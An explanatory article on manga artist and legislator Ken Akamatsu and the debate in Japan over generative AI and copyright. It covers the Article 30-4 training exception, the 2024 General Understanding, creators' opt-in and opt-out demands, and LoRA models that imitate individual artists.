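# Ken Akamatsu's questions in Japan's Diet on generative AI and copyright, 2023 to 2024

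## Akamatsu, the Diet committees and Japan's copyright rules for AI

Ken Akamatsu is a Japanese manga artist and politician. Since July 2022 he has sat in the House of Councillors, the upper house of Japan's parliament (the Diet), for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). He was the first manga creator to win a seat in the Diet.

Akamatsu's first years in the Diet coincided with two disputes over generative AI. Artists objected that developers were training AI models on published works without asking. They also objected to output that looked like a particular artist's work, sometimes from models tuned to imitate that artist. Both disputes depend on how the Copyright Act is interpreted. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, part of the education ministry, administers the Act. Japanese courts had barely begun to deal with either dispute, so creators and companies had to rely largely on the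 government's interpretation. Diet committees are one place where members can make the government state it.

No minutes or press reports found so far link Akamatsu by name to a dated committee exchange on generative AI in 2023 or 2024, though he may still have asked about it. His views from the period appear in a June 2023 speech, and the government's appear in its own documents and its answers to other members.

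### From manga to the government benches

Akamatsu was born in Nagoya in 1968 and debuted as a manga artist in 1993. His first serial, *A.I. Love You*, lost its place in a weekly magazine and moved to a monthly, according to his *年表で見る山田太郎と赤松健の表現の自由の闘いの歴史* (2022), a timeline on his website. *Love Hina* (1998–2001) made him well known and won the Kodansha Manga Award, and he continued publishing with *Negima!* and *UQ Holder!* until 2022. By then his manga had a circulation of more than 50 million copies.

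He had also spent a decade in copyright politics, mostly on the side of looser rules, when illustrators came to him in 2023 wanting stricter law on AI. In 2011 he launched a free, advertising-funded site for out-of-print manga, now called Manga Library Z. The same year he warned that the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, would "destroy" Japan's fan-made comics. One fear was that prosecutors could pursue copyright offences without a complaint from the rights holder, which would expose fan artists even if the original author tolerated their work. In 2019 he and the Japan Cartoonists Association, where he had become a managing director in 2018, raised concerns about a plan to widen the ban on downloading illegally posted images.

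The timeline on Akamatsu's website shows his career alongside that of Taro Yamada, whom he met during the dispute over revising Japan's child pornography law. The two are easy to confuse because Yamada now sits in the same chamber for the same party and has also asked the government about AI and copyright.

Akamatsu won his seat on the Liberal Democratic Party's national proportional list, so he has no home district. The party's election bulletin listed his occupation as manga artist. Within a year he was deputy secretary general of the party's AI project team, part of its Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, and a board member of its subcommittee on digital content. He described these posts in a speech at a copyright symposium on 10 June 2023. A wiki has reposted the speech in English translation, with someone else's critical remarks in brackets. Akamatsu (2023), in *US-Asia Comparative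 Copyright Law Roundtable*, presented himself "not just as a legislator, but also as a creator" and as an officer of a rights holders' organisation. He said the party's teams had invited OpenAI, Stability AI and Microsoft to hearings, and that he always asked whether they were prepared to pay creators. He said all three answered yes. He also reported receiving dozens of direct messages a day, particularly from beginner and intermediate illustrators, many of them with grievances.

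On 13 November 2024, Akamatsu became parliamentary vice-minister for education, culture, sports, science and technology, with a second post for reconstruction. A parliamentary vice-minister is a Diet member who serves below the minister and can answer for the ministry in committee. Akamatsu, who had been asking questions in the Diet, could now answer them for the ministry that contains the Agency for Cultural Affairs. Since 18 September 2026 he has been parliamentary vice-minister at the Digital Agency and the Cabinet Office. He also publishes a diary of his life in the Diet, and its fifth volume, *赤松健の国会にっき 5*, came out in December 2025.

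### How a committee question works

The Diet does most of its detailed work in specialised committees. In the House of Councillors, the Education, Culture and Science Committee handles copyright. Members also raise AI in the special committee on regional revitalisation and digital society, and in the audit committee, where they can question any part of the government.

Members normally tell the ministries their questions beforehand, and officials draft the replies. The Ministry of Justice (2025) prepared one such draft for 22 May 2025, when Katsuo Yakura of the Komeito party was to ask the justice minister about a planned database of civil judgments. He was to ask what the ministry would do if AI systems learned from the database and produced biased or false accounts of the law, which then spread on social media. The officials wrote out the question in full and, beneath it, an answer in short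 spoken phrases, saying that the ministry would watch how people used the data and take necessary steps in line with the government's overall AI policy. They were more candid in a reference note below the answer. The bill would allow the database's operator to cancel a misbehaving user's contract, but the officials conceded that this was hard to call a quick remedy.

The minister may answer a question in person or leave it to a vice-minister or a senior official whom the committee has agreed to hear. Under Article 63 of the Constitution, ministers must attend when a house of the Diet requires an explanation from them. An official often answers technical questions, and which official depends on how the government has divided responsibility for the subject.

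On 29 March 2023 Taro Yamada raised AI in the special committee on regional revitalisation and digital society. His digest of the session, *地デジ特 質疑 ダイジェスト* (2023), lists six questions on AI policy. In two of them he asked what kind of AI development the legislature had meant to make lawful under Article 30-4, the exception that covers most AI training, and what kind would remain unlawful. Yamada's *地方デジタル特別委員会* (2024) gives the replies to his opening questions. The deputy head of the Cabinet Office's secretariat for intellectual property strategy acknowledged that it was unclear how much human creative contribution made an AI output a copyrighted work, and that a large volume of output might lead to widespread infringement. A science and technology official said that the government's AI strategies, which began in 2019, had given no direction on copyright. Yamada's *新サイバー犯罪条約* (2024) records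 that five days later, in the audit committee, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told him that AI's relation to the copyright system still raised unresolved issues.

As a ruling-party member, Akamatsu could ask officials for their views at party meetings, and his project team heard from companies directly. But answers given in committee go into the minutes, where anyone can quote them. The Digital Agency's *[Explanation of Government AI GENAI App] Investigation and analysis of parliamentary answers* (2026) describes a tool for drafting replies, built on the premise that officials often consult past questions and answers and find keyword searches slow. Once a ministry has given its reading of the law in committee, officials are therefore likely to repeat it.

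A minister's answer in the Diet is only the executive's interpretation of the law. Article 76 of the Constitution binds judges only to the Constitution and the laws. If an artist sues a developer, the developer can cite the answer as evidence of what the government thinks a copyright exception covers, but the judge can disagree.

The Diet amended the Copyright Act in 2023, but none of the changes concerned AI training. The government submitted the bill in March and both houses passed it unanimously, according to JIIMA (2023), a document-management association. The education ministry's summary, MEXT (2023), says that people who cannot establish whether an owner would permit a use can now apply to the Agency's commissioner, deposit compensation and use the work for a limited time. This scheme was close to the concerns of Akamatsu, who had run a library of out-of-print manga. Other changes allowed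 wider official use of works online and revised how damages for piracy are calculated. Momii (2023), the Agency's copyright director, reviewed copyright policy that October in *最近の著作権政策の動向* and covered the amendment and AI under separate headings.

### The terms of the argument

*General understanding on AI and copyright in Japan* (Aoki, 2024) starts from the point that Japanese law has no general doctrine of fair use. The law instead lists specific exceptions. Japan adopted one for computer analysis of works in 2009, and a 2018 amendment broadened it into the present Article 30-4. Under that article, anyone may use a work without permission, to the extent necessary, when the purpose is not to enjoy what the work expresses. The article gives data analysis as an example, and most AI training is covered on that basis.

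The enjoyment purpose is the aim of having someone experience the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work. Reading a manga for the story has this purpose, while running its pages through a program to extract statistical patterns does not. If someone analyses a work but also has an enjoyment purpose, Article 30-4 does not apply.

A proviso at the end of the article excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, judged by the kind of work, its purpose and how it is used. The Agency's standard example was copying a database sold for data analysis in order to do that same analysis, which cuts into the owner's market. Throughout 2023, it was unclear how much more the proviso covered.

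Lawyers divide a model's life into two stages, training and generation, and an act can be lawful at one stage and infringing at the other. In training, a developer collects and copies works to build or adjust the model. In generation, someone uses the model to make output and may publish or sell it. Tsujimoto (2026), in *生成ＡＩと著作権法に関する検討*, follows the same sequence and notes that the developer and the user are usually different people.

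AI output infringes copyright only if it meets both of the conditions that apply to human work, similarity and reliance. Similarity means that the new work shares creative expression with the existing one, not just a style or idea. Reliance means that the new work is based on the existing one rather than resembling it by coincidence. The Agency already held this position in June 2023, when JST, the Japan Science and Technology Agency, reported the Agency's warning that people who posted AI images carelessly could infringe without knowing it and in some cases face criminal penalties.

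Fine-tuning blurs the division into stages, because the user often does it. It means training an existing model further on a smaller set of works to steer its output. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this with less computation. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are large tables of numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves each original table W unchanged and trains a correction, the product of two thin tables B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, LoRA adjusts 16,000. The result is a small add-on file that is easy to share, and people often make one to imitate a single artist. Akamatsu singled out businesses that profit from such files as a major concern among the illustrators who wrote to him.

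### The General Understanding

The government's fullest account of how these rules apply to AI is the General Understanding on AI and Copyright. A subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs, the Agency's advisory body, published it on 15 March 2024. Rights holders feared infringement in training and output, developers were unsure what they were allowed to do, and users worried about infringing by accident. According to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, the document was meant to address such concerns without waiting for court precedents to accumulate.

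According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), the council's copyright subdivision gave the task to its Legal System Subcommittee on 30 June 2023, and the review began on 26 July. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' progress report of 11 December, *文化審議会著作権分科会法制度小委員会における議論の状況について* (2023), shows that officials were still asking when an enjoyment purpose exists alongside analysis, and whether the proviso covers training on pirated copies. *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, by the copyright scholar Ueno, summarises the finished document as covering infringement in training, infringement in output, and whether AI output can itself have copyright.

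Akamatsu had recommended a similar order of work in his June 2023 speech, a few weeks before the subcommittee started. He argued that amending the Act would take until at least 2025, so it made sense to settle what the existing wording meant first and to use guidelines in the meantime.

The General Understanding is guidance that binds neither courts nor companies. It gives the subcommittee's interpretation of the Copyright Act, which the Diet left unchanged on this point. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) discusses it alongside two cases in which Japanese newspapers, including the Asahi and the Nikkei, have sued a generative AI business over its use of their articles. The newspapers are claiming around 2.2 billion yen and seeking an injunction to stop the business from reproducing and delivering their articles.

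## Training on published works without permission

The newspapers suing over their articles are large companies with archives to sell, while the illustrators who wrote to Akamatsu mostly had pictures they had posted online. Article 30-4 governs the copying of both the articles and the pictures, but its proviso protects the newspapers considerably more than the illustrators.

### From a web page to a training set

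To train an image model on manga pages, a developer uses software to fetch the pages from websites and store copies, usually with a text description of each image. In *AIと著作権*, a talk to universities in October 2023, Momii (2023) explained that Japanese law requires anyone who copies a work to get the owner's consent unless an exception applies. An exact copy meets the tests of similarity and reliance for infringement, so a training set made without consent infringes copyright unless Article 30-4 covers it.

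Training to extract statistical patterns passes the enjoyment test even if the developer hopes people will enjoy the model's output, because the test concerns the expression in the copied pages. Training with mixed purposes is more contested. According to AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*, the Agency and most academics and practitioners think that any enjoyment purpose, even a secondary one, rules out the exception, but a minority reads the test differently.

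The Agency's December 2023 progress report raised a borderline case in which a company converts articles into vectors and has a generative model answer questions from them. Vectors are lists of numbers that let software find passages on a similar subject. In the General Understanding, the subcommittee found an enjoyment purpose where a company builds such a database to output the stored works' creative expression. The newspapers' suits look closer to this than to ordinary training. According to Chambers, the Asahi and Nikkei also allege unfair competition because the service gave users false answers while displaying the newspapers' names and articles as its sources. A ruling on that service might settle little about a model that was trained on the same articles but never displays them.

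### What the proviso excludes

The proviso can still exclude copying that passes the purpose test. The 2018 amendment had treated deep learning as not normally harmful to copyright owners, so in March 2023 Taro Yamada asked the government which cases the proviso was meant to cover.

The Agency's officials used a database sold for analysis as their standard example. By December they were considering two more examples, copying that gets around a technical block and copying from pirate sites. The subcommittee addressed all three in the General Understanding.

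It extended the database example to material that anyone can read free of charge. A newspaper might put its articles on a public website and also sell an organised feed of them for data analysis. A developer that copies from the website to avoid paying for the feed may fall under the proviso if it takes enough to reproduce the database's creative selection or arrangement. The harm is a lost sale in a market the owner has already entered.

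The technical block the subcommittee discussed most was robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists the pages that automated crawlers may fetch. Crawlers can ignore it. The subcommittee thought that doing so would normally fall under the proviso if the circumstances also suggested that the owner planned to sell the material as a database for analysis. The block is relevant as evidence of a future market, but an owner's objection to training does not, on its own, take a work outside Article 30-4.

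Pirated copies matter a good deal to manga artists, whose work circulates widely in illegal scans. The subcommittee told developers to refrain from knowingly collecting data from pirate sites, and warned that a company that did so would be more likely to bear responsibility if its model later produced infringing output. But it did not go as far as saying that the proviso applies, so training on pirated manga may still be lawful.

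The subcommittee also considered whether training unreasonably harms copyright owners when the model can flood the market with work in a similar style. Most members thought it did not, because copyright does not protect style. Some thought the proviso might apply if AI output replaced demand for a particular creator's work.

A publisher that sells datasets can use these readings, but they offer very little to an illustrator who posts drawings on social media, sells no dataset and writes "no AI training" in a profile.

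English-language coverage often omitted these distinctions. Some reports in 2023 said that Japan had exempted AI training from copyright. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, called the country a "machine learning paradise", a label that WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* traces to the 2018 provision. The National Law Review's *Japanese Government Identified Issues Related to AI and Copyrights* (2023) more carefully described an exception for information analysis, limited to necessary use and subject to the owner's interests. "Exempted" fairly describes most training in practice, but it leaves out the purpose test and the proviso, which are what the legal argument is about.

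### Four demands from creators

In his June 2023 speech, Akamatsu discussed four demands from people he had interviewed, whom he called "regulators of image-generating AI". The wiki's annotator inserted legal claims into the English text, and a reader could mistake them for Akamatsu's own.

The interviewees initially wanted the Diet to amend the proviso to state which training was prohibited. Akamatsu wanted the interpretation settled first because an amendment would take a long time. The annotator, not Akamatsu, adds that the government had recently changed its position and now thought training might be illegal where it involved "directly perceiving essential features of expression". This point also falls under the purpose test, where the Agency later discussed models tuned to reproduce their training data.

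Akamatsu was right about the timing, since the government had an interpretation ready within a year. But the illustrators presumably wanted a clearer proviso because they expected it to protect them. The clarification mostly confirmed that the law allows what they object to, so for them it was not a full substitute for amending the law.

#### Permission before training

The second demand was for a legal opt-in, under which developers could train only on works whose owners had agreed. Akamatsu was "hesitant" because he thought it could slow technological progress and would leave plenty of loopholes. A rule for images would probably have to cover text as well. He said no other country had such a system, and a Japanese opt-in would achieve nothing if other countries went on allowing unlicensed training.

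The proviso already requires courts to consider the kind of work and how people use it, so treating illustrations differently from text would be consistent with the article. Requiring permission is the ordinary rule in copyright, which Japan set aside for data analysis. In 2023 Britain's equivalent exception covered only non-commercial research, so on paper a commercial developer needed a licence.

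The argument about other countries is harder to answer. Copyright is territorial, so a company can copy works on servers abroad and then offer the finished model in Japan. An opt-in rule would bind developers that train in Japan but would not cover many of the models Japanese illustrators were complaining about. Supporters could reply that a partial rule is better than none, or that Japan could press other governments to follow, but they would have to accept some disadvantage to domestic developers in the meantime.

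The creators' best argument for opt-in is that it requires the company to find the artist and ask. Otherwise the artist has to find out which companies used the work, and most companies do not publish a list of what they copied. Many artists may also not be open to an offer. The annotator cites a survey in which 66.5 per cent of creators refused to let their work be used for machine learning whatever the payment. The note does not name the survey and appears on a page written by critics of AI, so the figure is weak evidence. Still, Akamatsu also reported that creators' feelings about image generators were mostly negative. He ended the speech by promising to respect people who say "Please don't use our work", but his position on opt-in left them no legal way to refuse.

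Technology companies wanted to keep the exception broad. In February 2024, the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group, commented on the draft General Understanding. It read the draft as based on existing law and called it extremely useful to business because it would make training data easier to collect and supply (JANE, 2024). The group argued that good AI needs a steady supply of good work from creators, and that AI companies and creators should build a "virtuous cycle". It also said that many AI developers already respect robots.txt. However, the cycle depends on creators earning a living, and an exception that lets developers train without paying does not protect creators' income.

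#### Taking works out

The third demand was an opt-out that would let artists have their images removed from the data a model had learned. Akamatsu objected on technical grounds. When a developer trains a typical image generator, it adds random noise to pictures and adjusts the model's weights until the model can predict the noise and remove it. Every picture is used to adjust the same weights, and the finished model has no separate file for each picture that could be deleted. Akamatsu described the model's contents as "a matrix that expresses noise removal methods". He said an artist could sue successfully if the model contained the image itself, but that without it the evidence becomes very complicated.

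That is broadly right, although image models can sometimes reproduce pictures that appeared many times in their training data. But the objection applies to removing a work from a finished model. Keeping a work out of the next model is much easier, because the developer can filter the data before training.

Komeito's *生成AIについての公開質問状に対する回答について* (2024) is a reply to the Japanese actors' union, which had asked the party whether the law on unlicensed training needed amending. It describes the European Union's rule, under which researchers may train on works without exception, but owners who take appropriate steps can keep their works out of commercial training. Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner, did not commit to an amendment but offered to discuss creators' protection further as technology and foreign law developed.

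An opt-out would not satisfy everyone who wants an opt-in. Critics on atwiki, the site that carries the annotated speech, say that it is unclear what would count as a valid refusal, that many people might never hear of the system, and that the burden could fall hardest on individual creators. They also cite press reports of AI companies getting around robots.txt by switching crawlers. An opt-in would face the same enforcement problem, but the other objections are good reasons to think that an opt-out would mainly help organisations with staff to manage it.

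Akamatsu was more enthusiastic about private arrangements. He welcomed efforts by image-sharing sites such as Pixiv to restrict AI, because some sites could then host AI work while others reassured artists who wanted nothing to do with it. These restrictions control what people post, but they do not stop a crawler from copying the drawings on a site that bans AI images.

### Disclosure and payment

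Akamatsu was most sympathetic to the fourth demand, from some creators, that the law make developers disclose what their models were trained on. He doubted that a legal duty was practical in the near term and proposed guidelines instead, but he agreed with the aim because disclosure would make it possible to offer creators fair payment.

Akamatsu modelled the payment on the agreement between YouTube and JASRAC, the body that collects royalties for Japanese music. YouTube pays JASRAC a share of its revenue, and JASRAC decides how to divide the money among rights holders. He suggested that companies such as OpenAI, Stability AI and Microsoft could pay a rights holders' organisation in the same way. Because paying every creator directly was not feasible, he was considering a fund to support manga, animation and illustration as a cultural programme.

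The speech lists several difficulties with a fund: it might not satisfy creators, AI companies were losing money, nobody knew how much they should pay, and young creators often do not belong to any rights holders' organisation. This last group overlaps with the beginner and intermediate illustrators who were writing to him, so the people with the most grievances might have been the least likely to benefit.

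A bigger problem with the comparison is that a developer relying on Article 30-4 needs no licence for most training, so it has little reason to pay beyond goodwill, reputation or the hope of better data. YouTube does need a licence to stream the music that JASRAC manages, and JASRAC can offer one because, as the annotator notes, rights holders have entrusted or transferred their rights to it. YouTube can also count how often people play a song, while a developer has no comparable measure of how much each drawing contributed to an output. An opt-in would have given rights holders something to sell, but Akamatsu had argued against it a few minutes earlier. The three companies may have told him they were willing to pay, but the plan did not oblige them to.

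Talks between the two sides continued. By May 2025 the Agency and the economy ministry had a network of rights holders and AI companies. Their summary, *AIと著作権に関する関係者ネットワークの総括* (2025), lists the Japan Cartoonists Association, Adobe, Google and Sakana AI as members.

Disclosure was harder to get, even in the government's own meetings. A panel on intellectual property and AI heard from Microsoft Japan and the newspaper publishers' association on 7 November 2023. The panel kept Microsoft's slides private at the company's request, according to the minutes published by the Prime Minister's Office, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第３回）* (2023). A company may have ordinary commercial reasons for withholding its slides, and the same reasons apply to its training data.

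The panel met on 24 October 2025 for the first time since its interim report (*AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第８回）*, 2025). A non-binding code for AI companies, the form Akamatsu had recommended three years earlier, followed in August 2026. By then the Diet would have had time to pass a statute, even by his own estimate of how long an amendment takes. A company that declines to follow the code breaks no law, and an illustrator who suspects that a model learned from her drawings cannot use the code to force the developer to answer.

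## Output that resembles a creator's work, and models tuned on one artist

In his June 2023 speech, Akamatsu said creators were frustrated at how easily other people could extract elements of their designs and profit from them. He thought an artist who sued over a LoRA would find it hard to win, partly because Article 30-4 allows most training. The English text gives his second reason as "images are not protected by copyright". Japanese copyright does cover drawings, so the translator probably wrote "images" where Akamatsu said "styles".

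### Style and expression

Copyright does not protect ideas, and Japanese lawyers generally consider an artist's style an idea. The General Understanding explains that if one person could own an idea, others could not use it to express themselves, which would conflict with freedom of expression and academic freedom. It adds that letting everyone use ideas leads to more works, which serves the Act's aim of developing culture. Manga artists also benefit from this rule, since many learned to draw by imitating older artists.

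To decide when output goes beyond style, the subcommittee adopted a test the Supreme Court set in 2001. A new work is similar to an old one if a viewer can directly perceive in it the essential features of the old work's expression. Commonplace touches do not count. The Agency's progress report of December 2023 had left open whether AI output called for a different approach. By March the subcommittee had decided to judge AI output the way courts judge human work, though it recorded a view that the ease of creating with AI should affect how broadly courts read "essential features".

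The subcommittee noted that someone who generates imitations in bulk, even if they copy only an artist's style, could owe damages under general tort law if they intentionally or negligently harm another person's business or personal interests. The artist would have to prove both the harm and its cause.

### Reliance when the model has seen the work

To decide whether a human artist relied on an earlier work, courts consider whether the artist had a chance to see it and how closely the new work resembles it. With generative AI, however, a user can produce a near copy of a picture they have never seen. In December 2023 the Agency's officials were still asking how to treat such cases. The subcommittee's answer depends on what the user knew and what the developer used for training.

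If the user knew the work and generated something that shares its creative expression, the user relied on the work, just as if they had drawn the picture by hand. This includes a user who feeds the picture into an image generator or types in the work's title. A court can infer the user's knowledge without direct proof if the artist shows that the user had access to the work or that the two pictures are extremely similar.

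If the user did not know the work but the developer trained the model on it, the subcommittee treated the training as access. A court would then normally presume reliance, and the user may have infringed. The user can rebut the presumption by showing that the model cannot output the creative expression of its training works, for instance because a filter blocks it. Some participants opposed even this defence because they thought the model had still learned from the work, and that a filter could only show that the user was not negligent.

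This rule is strict for someone who typed an innocent prompt, but the remedies against them are limited. The artist can get an injunction against an innocent user, but damages require intent or negligence, and criminal penalties require intent. The subcommittee thought an innocent user might still have to pay a reasonable licence fee, because they would have gained something at the artist's expense.

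Infringement requires both similarity to a work and dependence on it. If the user did not know the work and the developer did not train on it, the resemblance is a coincidence and there is no infringement, however close the two pictures are. JST's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023) gave the test in English as "similarity or dependence", which would make even a coincidence unlawful.

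The last two situations differ only in what the training data contained, and usually only the developer knows that. A user who says a resemblance is accidental would like to prove that the picture was not in the data, while an artist would like to prove that it was. In December the officials had asked what legal basis there might be for making a company disclose its data in such a dispute. Akamatsu favoured disclosure for creators' sake, but it would help innocent users too.

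### Training on a single creator's pictures

An artist can also object to the copying done to train a LoRA, whatever the LoRA later produces. That objection succeeds only if Article 30-4 does not apply, which usually depends on whether the LoRA's maker had an enjoyment purpose.

A Cabinet Office paper gives the example of a studio that extracts information from landscape photographs to make a computer-generated film. If the studio wants viewers to perceive the photographs' essential expressive features in the film, it is using the photographs partly for enjoyment, and Article 30-4 does not cover the copying. The same reasoning applies to someone who trains a LoRA to reproduce an illustrator's creative expression.

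The December 2023 progress report raised questions about two kinds of fine-tuning. In the first, the developer wants the model to output its training data "as is". In the second, the developer doesn't intend this but uses a small set of works, so the output shows their strong influence. By March the subcommittee had decided that the first kind has an enjoyment purpose, and had widened it to include fine-tuning aimed at outputting all or part of the works' creative expression. A developer therefore cannot avoid this finding by showing that the copies are inexact. For the second kind, the answer depends on whether the developer's aim amounts to producing output in which people can directly perceive the original expression.

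The subcommittee then turned to models tuned on one creator's work. It accepted that a shared style does not make such training unlawful. But a small set of one person's pictures may also share creative expression, and a maker who trains a model to output that expression has an enjoyment purpose. This is probably the most useful passage in the document for illustrators, although the subcommittee did not explain how to recognise such a set. A set in which most of the pictures show the same character is likely to be the easiest to recognise.

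The artist also has to prove the developer's aim at the time of copying. Courts can consider outward circumstances as well as what the developer says, but an occasional lookalike is not normally enough. Under the final text, lookalikes count as evidence if they occur "remarkably frequently", in the English translation by Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee. The word "remarkably" was not in the draft of 20 December 2023. It was added after Ueno objected that companies might feel unable to rely on Article 30-4 unless they prevented even frequent lookalikes. The addition makes an artist's case harder to prove. Lookalikes that users deliberately sought do not count against the developer.

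Some legal commentators read the law more permissively than the subcommittee did, and others more strictly. Ueno reports a view that data analysis can never have an enjoyment purpose, because Article 30-4 lists it as an example of use without one. Other commentators argue that training on a single creator, such as Studio Ghibli or the manga artist Akira Toriyama, could damage future sales and so fall under the proviso. The training could then be unlawful even if the output copied only style. This reading would give illustrators much more protection, but it would also let copyright owners restrict training to prevent imitation of style, which copyright allows at the generation stage.

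If the training was unlawful, the artist may want the model destroyed. The subcommittee thought courts would normally refuse, because a trained model is not usually a copy of the works it was trained on. However, a model highly likely to produce output similar to a training work may legally count as a copy, and a court could then order its destruction. Akamatsu had thought a lawsuit would be much harder without a stored image, but on the subcommittee's reading, the model's output may be enough. This probably helps more against a LoRA than a large general model, since a small file tuned on one artist is more likely to repeat her pictures and costs much less to replace.

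### Fifty pictures and two outputs

Suppose someone downloads fifty pictures by one illustrator, trains a LoRA on them and uploads the LoRA to a sharing site. One picture shows a girl in a diving helmet asleep on the roof of a sunken tram, with three herons on the wire above her.

Someone who trains a LoRA on fifty pictures by one illustrator and publishes it needs either permission or an exception to copy the pictures for training. If he only wants to reproduce the illustrator's soft outlines and washed-out greens, and the pictures have nothing else in common, Article 30-4 probably covers him. If the same girl in a helmet appears in most of them and he wants people to be able to generate her, he has an enjoyment purpose and loses that exception. If he trained the LoRA purely for himself, the separate exception for private use could cover the copying in either case, but it would not let him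 pass the pictures on as a dataset. He would also struggle to call his purpose private if he planned from the start to publish the LoRA.

A user of the LoRA then asks for a boy repairing a bicycle. The resulting image has the outlines and the greens but takes no figure or arrangement from the fifty pictures. It shares only their style, so it does not infringe, even though the LoRA clearly learned from the illustrator. This is true even if the man had no right to copy her pictures, in which case she may have a claim against him for the copying but not against the user for the new image.

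Another user types "sleeping diver, flooded city" and gets a picture of a girl in a helmet on a tram roof, with three herons in the same positions as in the original. Anyone may draw a flooded city, but this arrangement of helmet, tram and birds is probably creative expression, so the output is similar to the original. A user who knew the original relied on it. Even if the user had never heard of the illustrator, a court would normally presume reliance, because the man trained the LoRA on that picture.

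The second user can generate the image and look at it at home under the private-use exception, but posting or selling it could infringe. The subcommittee assessed intent and negligence separately for making an image and for using it later. A user who posted the picture innocently might only have to take it down. If the illustrator complained and the user kept selling prints, it would be hard to call the later sales innocent.

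If the sleeping diver appeared in only one of a thousand images, the illustrator could infer little about why the man made the LoRA. If the diver appeared in a third of them, whatever users asked for, the illustrator would have evidence that he meant to reproduce her work, and an argument for having the file destroyed.

### Official, paid models

Akamatsu did not want artists to depend on lawsuits. In the June 2023 speech he proposed official LoRAs, which developers would make with the artist's permission and offer for a fee, most of which would go to the artist. He hoped that "a powerful and easy-to-use official version" would drive out the unofficial ones, as iTunes, Spotify and Netflix had replaced CD ripping and file sharing. He also knew people who could no longer draw because of a stroke or Parkinson's disease, and thought the technology might let them draw in their own style again.

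A contract of this kind avoids a problem with a general levy on AI training. The December 2023 progress report expressed doubt that the Copyright Act could justify a compensation scheme, since training under Article 30-4 is not supposed to harm any interest the Act protects. An artist and a developer can agree on a price whether or not the Act could justify such a scheme.

The comparison with music is imperfect because file sharers were mostly copying songs unlawfully, so record companies could sue them while the paid services grew. An unofficial LoRA that reproduces only style may be entirely lawful, and many are free. An official version would have to offer something extra, perhaps better source material, the artist's approval or a guarantee. Akamatsu pointed to Adobe's image generator Firefly. Adobe had promised to support Firefly's business customers if someone sued them over an image.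 He also wanted guidelines that would have users record which tools they used.

Most creators in the survey that the wiki's annotator cites refused training at any price, but the others could still sign up to a voluntary scheme. The more serious problem is that the scheme does nothing for the artists who refuse. They would have no official LoRA to compete with the unofficial ones, and by Akamatsu's account they would struggle to win in court. His example of a participant was also "a particular famous artist", and fewer people would pay to use the styles of the less experienced illustrators who were writing to him.

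### A LoRA without the artist's own pictures

Akamatsu returned to the subject in a social media post, of uncertain date, about Kishin Higuchi, the artist of the manga *Ekijin no Karute*. Someone had used Civitai, a model-sharing site, to release a LoRA that imitated Higuchi's drawing. Peters reports in *Japanese Politician Suggests AI Protection Is Coming for Manga Artists* that the discovery left Higuchi depressed. He disavowed all fan art of his series and publicly asked better-known artists, including George Morikawa, for guidance.

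According to the notice on Civitai, the LoRA's maker had created all the training images and used no illustrator's copyrighted work. Akamatsu replied that this did not settle the matter. In the rough English version that Peters quotes, he says that a product "can be copyrighted" if it meets the tests of similarity and reliance, which makes sense only if he meant it can infringe copyright. He added that both the LoRA's maker and its users might be infringers. He also said the government was considering rights outside copyright, such as publicity rights, which let well-known people control the commercial use of their names and likenesses.

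His point about reliance fits the General Understanding. Even if the notice was true, people who chose the LoRA because it imitated Higuchi probably knew his manga, and their knowledge would be enough to establish reliance. The underlying model might also have been trained on his pages already. A maker who produced imitations to train the LoRA on must have known what they were imitating. If those pictures contained Higuchi's creative expression, making them may have infringed his copyright before the training began. If they shared only his style, neither the LoRA nor output that stayed within that style would infringe his copyright, and he would need a claim under another law.

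The maker's liability is less certain. The subcommittee started from the position that the user who generates an infringing image is responsible for it, though a court can sometimes hold the developer responsible too. It thought this more likely where a business tuned a model on a small set of works to produce output strongly influenced by them, knew that infringement was probable and failed to take available steps to prevent it. The subcommittee expected most developers to be businesses but did not limit the term to them, so the warning may also apply to an individual who uploads a LoRA.

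### Ghibli-style images

By April 2025, people were using AI to turn photographs into pictures that looked like Studio Ghibli's films. On 16 April, a member raised the same questions about these images in the House of Representatives Cabinet Committee. RightsTech's *Japanese lawmakers are coming for your AI-generated, Studio Ghibli-style images* reports that Hirohiko Nakahara, an education ministry official, answered that the courts would ultimately decide whether users had infringed copyright. Akamatsu was by then a vice-minister in that ministry.

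Nakahara's answer did not change the law, although the headline suggests a crackdown. A family photograph redrawn with the studio's colours and rounded faces probably shares only the studio's style. If the picture also includes a recognisable Totoro, it is likely to share creative expression, and a user who asked for Totoro by name could hardly deny knowing the character.
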